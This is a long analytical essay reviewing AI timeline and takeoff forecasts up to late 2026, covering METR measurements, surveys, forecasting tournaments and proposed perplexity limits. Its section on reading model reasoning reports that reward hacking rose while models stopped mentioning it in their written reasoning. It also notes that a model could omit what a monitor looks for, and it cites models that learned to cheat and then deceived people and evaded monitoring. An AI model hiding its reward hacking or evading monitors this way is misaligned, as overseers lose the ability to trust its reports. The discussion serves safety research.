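The single most likely year for AGI in the *AI 2027* forecasts was 2027, but the median forecasts were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2026 a 10 percent chance, 2027 a 20 percent chance, and 2028 and 2029 10 percent each, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Some newspapers, including *The Guardian*, compared the old most likely year with the new model's results, which overstated how far the forecasts had moved. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects the comparison and lists the medians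 of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland going back years. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The April 2026 figures apply a later shift of about a year and a half.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before December | 2029 | 2050 (from July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
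| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 mainly because the forecasters rebuilt their model. With Lifland's median settings, the date when AI matches the best programmers moved from January 2027 in one version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. New estimates for various settings, slower growth in staff and computing power, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

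The first of those changes fixed real mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even as new ideas became harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated how much AI would help in the meantime. But METR's later estimate suggests that early help from AI was much larger than the corrected model predicted. Correcting an error can make a forecast less accurate if another error had been offsetting it.

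### Three methods that agreed

Forecast dates started to move earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from five and a half months to four or four and a half. At a four-month rate, eight doublings take 32 months instead of 44. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought necessary, measured on tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

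By the summer, the forecasters wanted methods that depended less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. They subtract 1 from the speedup, because a speedup of 1 means no help, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that full automation was equivalent to a twentyfold speedup. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, full automation would arrive in May 2028.

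This method is also sensitive to the estimate of today's speedup. Starting from the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in April gives September 2027, while starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, gives the spring of 2030.

The third method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when AI could do all its coding. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results first, so he became somewhat more confident when all three methods gave similar dates.

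The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simpler version of the speedup method before choosing his inputs for it. The August forecasts were close to the earlier ones, and less than three months later all of them looked too slow.

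### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the project's model-based ones, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. By this one measure, progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the project had judged that overall progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

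All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress down. They use that name for AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They reached these conclusions by several routes:

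| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report along an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
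| Use Davidson's toy model, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The strongest part of the case is that several of the simple extrapolations don't include any further acceleration from AI research, so someone who doubts the feedback loop can still get a date in 2027 or 2028 from them. However, the methods rely heavily on evidence about Anthropic, much of it reported by the company's own staff or hidden from the public. If Anthropic's recent pace was a temporary spurt, most of the dates are too early.

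In the last method, the forecasters run the model many times with different settings and discard every run that doesn't match the reported speedup. The remaining runs were very unlikely under the model. If the speedup has a cause that the model leaves out, these runs may also be wrong about what happens next. When the forecasters also require that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates move later, because the speedup then grows more slowly than in most of the runs that match the reported speedup.

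The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They looked for reasons why their model's predictions had been off but reached no firm conclusion. The reason matters for the new dates because different explanations imply different rates of future progress. If the model had underestimated how useful AI is for programming, for example, it might still be right about how hard it is to automate the rest of research.

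### One assumption about research judgement

Ron Bodkin's change to the model isolates this problem. His November 2026 LessWrong post splits AI research into three steps: researchers run small experiments, try the best result at full scale, and find out whether it was worth having. Two kinds of judgement link the steps. "Transfer" is the share of a small experiment's gain that remains at full scale. "Validity" is how well an improvement in the measured score carries over to what the researchers want, such as a more useful or original model.

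Suppose a new method raises a score by 10 percent in a small experiment, 80 percent of that gain survives at full scale, and only half of the surviving gain has real value. The real gain is then 4 percent. Running more small experiments might find a method that raises the score by 20 percent, but half of the gain that survived at full scale would still have no real value.

An AI can practise transfer by comparing small runs with large ones and learning from the differences. Validity is harder to practise because nobody has a reliable score for it. Bodkin therefore assumes that AI improves much more slowly at validity than at transfer. He measures both skills in standard deviations. If a skill follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84 percent of people.

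| Improvement in validity, per year of progress at the 2025 pace | Date when AI beats top experts at virtually everything |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations, the same as transfer | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

The first date is close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. Changing this one assumption delays the result by 20 months. Bodkin's slower figure and the assumption that both kinds of judgement improve equally fast are both guesses. A benchmark that tested whether AI can tell a useful result from a high score would help settle the date more than another programming test.

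In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to the same part of the forecast, arguing that evidence of faster AI research can't show how soon AI will master everything else. Many people who forecast later dates already expected AI to become good at AI research, but they doubt that it could then collect the data needed to match experts in other fields. METR's assessment didn't address that question.

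He also suspects that AI caused less of the speedup. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without more help from AI. If the effects multiply, AI and everything else would account for a factor of only about 1.5 in a total speedup of 1.9.

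His other evidence comes from a survey at OpenAI in which researchers said what they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to each researcher working about 1.3 times as fast. His earlier analysis had used a sevenfold gain to explain METR's result, a gain that would imply Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. The survey's wording weakens the comparison, because the researchers would still have had GPT-5.2. The 1.3 therefore measures the gain from one generation of AI to another, and the gain over having no AI must be larger. Still, the question is a good one because people may find it easier to judge what they would give up than how many times faster they work.

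In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Without any slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He concludes that a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. That seems right, given that one uncertain setting can move the date by 20 months.

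### What surveys ask

Surveys of larger groups give later dates, but the answers depend heavily on wording and shift too much from year to year to be a stable guide to timing. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave medians of 2047 and 2116, some people estimated the chance that a milestone would arrive by a given year, while others named the year by which it would have a given chance of arriving. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. They also report that the 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before, and that the date for full automation of labour had come forward by 48 years.

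Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. People at the companies see unreleased models, which could make them better informed, but they also work among colleagues who expect fast progress. The interviews took place just before October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up according to METR's main fit, so some of the researchers may have since changed their answers.

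For takeoff speed, a conditional question is more useful than a date. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. In one question, participants estimated how likely the rate of AI progress was to more than triple after AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks, if that happened by 2027. This separates the speed of takeoff from the date it starts, so people who disagree about when AI will match researchers can still compare their views of the consequences. However, a sample of 18 is too small to represent either group, and the threshold excludes a doubling like the one METR later estimated at Anthropic.

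### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters made more precise predictions about 2025, and their errors went in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of the year, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 81 percent. The same forecasters predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted in *AI 2027*.

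Progress looked behind schedule from the test alone and ahead of schedule from revenue alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much after overestimating progress. It found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to predict higher scores. But a person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor measure of how close human-level AI is.

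Progress can fall short of the fastest forecasts and still speed up enough to matter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. Time horizons didn't get that far, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Yet by his figures, the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days to about 135. Over three years, time horizons would grow almost 280-fold at the faster rate, compared with 37-fold at the historical one.

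In March 2026, Cotra wrote that her January software forecasts felt much too conservative. When she made them, the best time horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR's central estimate for it was already 12 hours, though the measurement was too imprecise to show how far off her forecasts were.

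Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that AI would make research engineering at leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. It also forecast that Anthropic's prediction would have clearly failed by mid-2027. The first forecast now looks low if Cotra is right that Anthropic's researchers do ten days of work in one. The second could still be right, because a company can automate a lot of engineering without having AI that matches people at everything.

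Some much older forecasts compared computers with the brain and extrapolated until computers caught up. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50 percent chance by 2028. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then changed the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and nobody can properly score the other forecasts until their dates arrive. They look good now mainly because many forecasters expect similar dates.

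Later versions of the method tended to predict progress that was too slow. Cotra's 2020 report on the computing power needed to match the brain gave a median of 2050 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the same model with updated figures gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His error was partly in the inputs, which forecasters can check every year. It is much harder to check in advance how fast AI will improve once it does all the research.

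Even an accurate forecast may appear to fail if it persuades people to act. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were inconsistent about whether to allow for a slowdown. In November it called for companies to pause or pace their work. If they do and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that would not show that the forecast was wrong. Someone grading it would have to estimate how fast the companies would have gone otherwise.

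## Whether understanding improves as a takeoff approaches

In 2008, forecasters of an AI takeoff had no system to study that resembled the one they were worried about. By late 2026, they could study language models that do some AI research, along with a little internal data from the companies that build them. This offers some hope of reducing the blindside effect, which is the harm a transition does because it arrives before people expect it or understand the systems that cause it. If people learn more every year, they should be better prepared for a later takeoff.

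The hope depends on several separate claims, and some of them hold up much better than others.

### Evidence from more similar systems

Hanson and Yudkowsky had to argue from chimpanzees, nuclear reactors and the world economy because no AI of their day could do research. In 2026, economists could ask how much more research Anthropic's staff did with a better model. Staff surveys are a crude way to find out, but they concern AI speeding up AI research, which is what the dispute is about. Later systems should provide better evidence still, because they will more closely resemble the AI that would drive a takeoff.

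However, the more progress separates two systems, the less they resemble each other, and the amount of progress in a year can vary widely. If AI research has sped up tenfold by the year before a takeoff, that year will contain a decade of progress at the old pace. A system that people have studied for the whole year will then be about as good a guide to the newest one as systems from 2016, such as AlphaGo, which could only play Go, are to those from 2026.

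The evidence should therefore become more relevant while progress is steady, but it could become less relevant once progress speeds up. It would also lose much of its value if Byrnes is right that a different kind of AI will overtake language models.

### Attention and money

In a May 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik wrote that most people ignored powerful AI because it seemed too distant or too much like science fiction. He doubted that this would last. He thought awareness might grow gradually, or an event like the launch of Sputnik might trigger it all at once. Then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates joined the discussion, and almost every major news outlet ran at least an article or two. In February 2015 Tomasik added a note that the publicity had come "far sooner than I imagined it would".

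This is one person's surprise, but it is a useful example of a forecaster being too pessimistic about how society would react. By Tomasik's account, the trigger was a book, not a new AI system. Public attention can therefore come well before the technology, but its timing may depend on events that have little to do with how close the technology is.

AI developers have since taken notice. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic to do the same, and Anthropic published its own curve four days later. He also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI companies had agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards.

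More attention and money don't automatically produce more understanding. Companies spend heavily on making AI more capable, and competition gives them a reason to hide what they learn, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. In early 2026, after years of growing interest, Sarma and colleagues still called the infrastructure for forecasting AI immature. Too few forecasts had come due to show which forecasters were reliable, and leading benchmarks often became too easy within two years. People with similar training in the same organisation often reached very different conclusions from the same data. Tomasik also allowed that AI might turn out like nuclear weapons, which countries can't stop building because of an arms race, even though everyone fears them.

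### A list of evidence made in advance

Arguments about takeoff have become easier to test because people can now name measurements that would change their minds. On January 20, 2026, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* listed observations that would make a software intelligence explosion more likely. The central quantity is r, the returns to software research. The writer expected some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Less than eleven months later, the main items stand roughly as follows:

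| Evidence on the list | Strength, as rated in January | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating when companies can't get many more chips | Strong | Not tested, because companies are still adding chips |
| Trials or other studies show that research labour brings compounding gains | Strong | Not yet; economists have estimated parts of the loop |
| Research turns out to need little computing power | Strong | Disputed; METR's findings count only against the most extreme bottleneck |
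| Companies make up for having fewer chips than rivals with talented staff | Medium | Hard to judge now that AI does some of the staff's work |
| Companies such as Anthropic report exponentially rising productivity | Weak | Partly arrived; staff estimates rose from fourfold to twelvefold |
| Mathematical or conceptual work proves especially useful for AI research | Weak | Not yet; Pachocki thinks an avalanche of such advances could come in 2027 |
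| Better algorithms keep arriving with little slowdown | Fairly weak | Arrived so far |

Most of the evidence so far is of kinds the writer considered weak. The writer discounted gains in coding because, once AI does all the coding, progress will depend mainly on research taste. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is harder to classify. The writer had named faster progress at the leading companies as the most immediate sign, but warned that nobody would know whether it came from extra labour or from extra computing power for experiments. METR's redacted report only partly removes that doubt.

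The companies also differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. Anthropic may be further along than Google, or the two assessments may have used different standards for what counts as acceleration.

*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a conclusion much like the table's, that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but highly uncertain and that targeted experiments would be the best way to improve it. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study the tasks AI has yet to master and what is holding it back, such as how much data it needs or whether it can learn on the job.

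A commenter on the January list doubted that any of these measurements would be informative, because an explosion might depend on some mental ability that people can hardly increase but AI could, such as getting good ideas from very few experiments. The commenter compared this to COVID-19, whose rate of spread couldn't be predicted from the number of years before it appeared. When an AI system fails to start an explosion, we learn only that its own abilities weren't enough. The writer replied that early in a takeoff, AI systems will probably work much like a large human workforce, so low returns today would make it harder for a takeoff to start. Both points seem right. Measurements made before a takeoff should be better evidence of whether one can start than of how far it will go.

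Nobody has a true scale of capability, which further weakens the measurements. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same size as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in time horizons by 40 percent in October 2024. People choose benchmarks partly according to what current models can do, so both changes might come from the same flaw in measurement, even though the two results seem to confirm each other.

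### Reading a model's reasoning

Forecasts from trend lines extrapolate an AI's scores without considering how it produces them. Researchers would be harder to surprise if they could see how the AI reaches its answers. They can examine the network's internal activity or read the reasoning that many models write before answering.

Researchers have made progress in understanding what happens inside models, but the work is laborious. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers showed that a Claude model writing a rhyming poem picked the rhyming word before it wrote the rest of the line. At the time, it took them hours to trace the model's internal activity for even a short prompt. Researchers can learn from this work how one model does a particular task, but they are still a long way from predicting what the next model will be able to do.

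Written reasoning is much easier to use because it is in ordinary language, and other AI systems can check it in bulk. If a model writes that it will fake a test result, a monitor can catch it. This works only if the model writes down what it is actually doing, and Google found that training can make a model stop doing so.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's analysis of a small training run, separate from any released product, that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

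Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have thought that cheating had become slightly less common. If the 26 percent increase means 26 percent more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the model's written reasoning, its hacks still appeared in that reasoning at about the same rate. Companies can therefore avoid much of the damage by keeping written reasoning out of the grading. They would still miss some cheating, since even at the start one hack in nine did not appear in the reasoning.

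Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model with that skill could, in principle, leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Researchers learned about the skill only after people were already using the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist when Google released it. Cheng adds that no current model scores as high, so the skill has not grown with every new release.

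### AI as a forecaster

AI might make up for some of this delay by helping people to forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that a company founder at a conference said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Alexander believes him. But founders whose programs lost money had less reason to talk about it, so tournaments are a better guide to how well AI forecasts.

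Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's scores. Zero is an even match, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
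| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The people were clearly ahead in mid-2025. By the summer of 2026, the gap was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI program, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

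Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, and that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. That speed would be valuable in a takeoff, because AI forecasters could update an estimate every day, whereas METR needed about three months to assess Anthropic. Language models have already written most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' report on forecasting AGI, with people directing and checking them.

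Success in tournaments may not carry over to predicting a takeoff. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. That works well for elections or the Pope's travel plans, but there is no agreed set of past events that resemble a takeoff. Matching the best human forecasters is also less reassuring on a subject where specialists have shifted their own predicted dates by years within a few months.

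AI forecasters can still be overconfident and misapply probability, as people can. De Neufville expects them to contribute more by explaining why an outcome is likely and what would change it, since a probability alone gives a decision-maker little to act on.

### When understanding falls behind

People are therefore learning more, but they will be less surprised only if they learn fast enough. Suppose it takes a certain amount of time to study a new system well enough to understand it. By the end of that time, companies have built something better, so

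gap in understanding = time needed to study a system × pace of progress

If researchers need nine months to understand an advance, they are always nine months of progress behind. If better tools cut that time to six months while the pace of progress doubles, the researchers will be behind by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. To narrow the original gap, they would have to cut the time by more than half.

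The hopeful argument depends on understanding growing faster than the systems change. If METR is right about Anthropic, people studying its models would have to work about twice as fast as before to keep their understanding from falling further behind. AI forecasters and automated monitors may work that fast, but investigations are slow and benchmarks are missing. Nobody has measured the combined effect on understanding.

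People don't have to understand everything about a system to be ready for it. A quick test for one dangerous ability may be enough to make one decision. But the argument that understanding improves as a takeoff approaches is more convincing for the years before AI research speeds up than for the months when surprise would do the most harm. If researchers can't study the systems fast enough, companies could slow development.

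### Prediction loss as a speed limit

Pachocki proposed doing this by having AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity (pretraining loss expressed on another scale) and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

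Loss has advantages as a yardstick. It has remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy, and Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the reinforcement learning that it leaves out can add a great deal. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese article about Kaplan's reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own index:

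| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, though they came out almost three years apart. Someone who watched only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

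Loss is also only weakly tied to the abilities people care about, according to Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026). Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. A limit could therefore at most roughly halve the pace, if the leading companies' private models behave the same way. Ivanov isn't sure they do, especially if a limit led companies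 to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

Kaplan's reply raises that possibility too. According to the summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. The Chinese article cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit meant to give researchers time to understand AI could therefore lead companies to rely more on the stage of training that most needs monitoring.

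Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress would accumulate while the limit was in place. If a company then broke the limit, or the companies agreed to relax it, capability could jump most of the way back to the old trend, instead of growing smoothly as it would have without the policy.

A company might also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that contains one, because it gives that text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge an unusual choice of training data, which could raise perplexity for honest reasons.

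Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, preferably with restrictions on developing better algorithms. They think extra time is worth having unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay does good, and that companies could lift the limit gradually. That seems a reasonable case for using loss as one measure among several. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it appears, since Pachocki had himself named progress outside pretraining as a weakness, and Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. The milestone for understanding may be harder to agree on, because companies can measure loss to three decimal places but there is no comparable scale for how well people understand a model.

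### Which decisions can wait

Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked whether society would have advance notice of human-level AI, and argued that the answer should affect what people do beforehand. If many people will see it coming, someone will probably do the most urgent work once it is close. People who are concerned early should then concentrate on work that takes a long time, such as building institutions, redirecting research, or finding ways to get a clear warning sooner. They should also start on technical problems that a large group can't solve any faster than a small one.

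If human-level AI will surprise nearly everyone, only the small group already paying attention will prepare for it. That group should go straight to the most important work, such as finding ways to control moderately powerful AI. Grace therefore thought that a better estimate of how surprising AI will be could be valuable and take little work to get. Researchers could check how well specialists usually predict developments in their own fields, what warnings came before past surprises, and what kinds of evidence persuade people to act. She thought one person might substantially clarify several of these questions in less than a year, though she admitted that her case wasn't conclusive.

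The public is now concerned, which favours Grace's advice about work that takes a long time, but there may not be much time left. A decision can safely wait only if better knowledge could change it and people would still have time to act on that knowledge. Suppose a law that makes AI companies report their internal data takes eighteen months to pass and enforce, and the clearest signal of a takeoff comes twelve months ahead. Legislators who wait for the signal will be six months late, even if the signal is reliable.

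Another reason not to postpone reporting rules is that later decisions depend on the information they produce. According to the January list, existing transparency laws don't require companies to disclose most of the evidence on it. Delaying experiments on the returns to research labour, new tests for models, or the training of independent auditors would also leave later decisions with less information.

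Other choices can be adjusted as evidence comes in. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adapt jobs policy to observed changes in employment and productivity, and base security measures on what AI can actually do. They recommend agreeing in advance on triggers that would force a change of plan. Possible triggers include AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Agreeing on triggers early doesn't commit a government to a date, and it saves time arguing later about what counts as a signal.

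Companies and governments can also wait for better measurements before setting the exact level of a limit on AI development, provided they have already built the means to enforce one, because they can revise the level later. But a company can't recall a model once it has published the files that let anyone run it, so publication is the step to delay when people don't yet understand a model.

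## What could still leave people surprised

People can have plenty of evidence and still not act on it, because each is waiting for someone else to react first. Yudkowsky (2017) predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that this would happen with AI.

The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked eight groups of three students to answer a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Five groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

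Yudkowsky thinks the students believed in the smoke but were afraid of looking foolish. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because alarms are often false. But when an alarm goes off, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He argues that nothing would make it equally acceptable to react to AGI.

He also argued that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to some of the scientists working on them. A reader in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had seemed ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both can be right, in which case how close AI feels is a poor guide to when it will arrive. Yudkowsky's historical claim doesn't show how often technologies arrive early, because that would also require counting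 the ones that seemed decades away and were.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument that economic output could stay on trend until the very end. Something can also grow smoothly by one measure and still shock the public. Hijackers killed about 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, without anyone first flying a small plane into a building and killing 100. Even when a smaller event comes first, people may respond to it quite differently, as they did to the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people and changed far less.

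### The reaction so far

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, disagreed in his 2014 essay *Will AGI surprise the world?* with Yudkowsky's earlier prediction that each advance in AI would look to most people like just another press release. Muehlhauser expected governments and research funders to start responding once prestigious scientists said that AGI might be only a few decades away, as they had with ozone damage in the late 1970s and global warming in the late 1980s. But he doubted that they would coordinate well enough to get a good outcome, partly because AGI lends itself to arms races. He also worried that AGI might arrive unexpectedly, as a mathematical proof sometimes does after decades of failed attempts.

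The public reaction in 2026 fits his prediction fairly well. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the technology world as anxiously awaiting each update to METR's chart of time horizons, its mood shifting from feverish to panicked. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AP (2026) covered METR's assessment of Anthropic on November 5, the day it was published. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed.

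People in important positions can now say in public that they are worried about a takeoff, which removes much of the embarrassment Yudkowsky described. But the students in the smoke experiment had noticed the smoke too, so awareness may not be enough to make people act. Muehlhauser predicted that people would see AGI coming and still fail to coordinate. That danger is different from surprise, and public attention doesn't rule it out. Attention also doesn't help people agree on how close a takeoff is, because for that they need measurements that still work.

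### From one hour to 27

METR's time horizon is the best-known of those measurements, and its history shows how a good measurement can become less useful over time. METR sets the scale by timing skilled people on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
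| March 2025 | Best model at the time | About 1 hour |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About 110 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (interval of 5.3 to 66) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Interval of 8.5 to 55 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. Cotra adds that there were few very long tasks, and that researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them. If a model is tested on four such tasks and completes three, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent.

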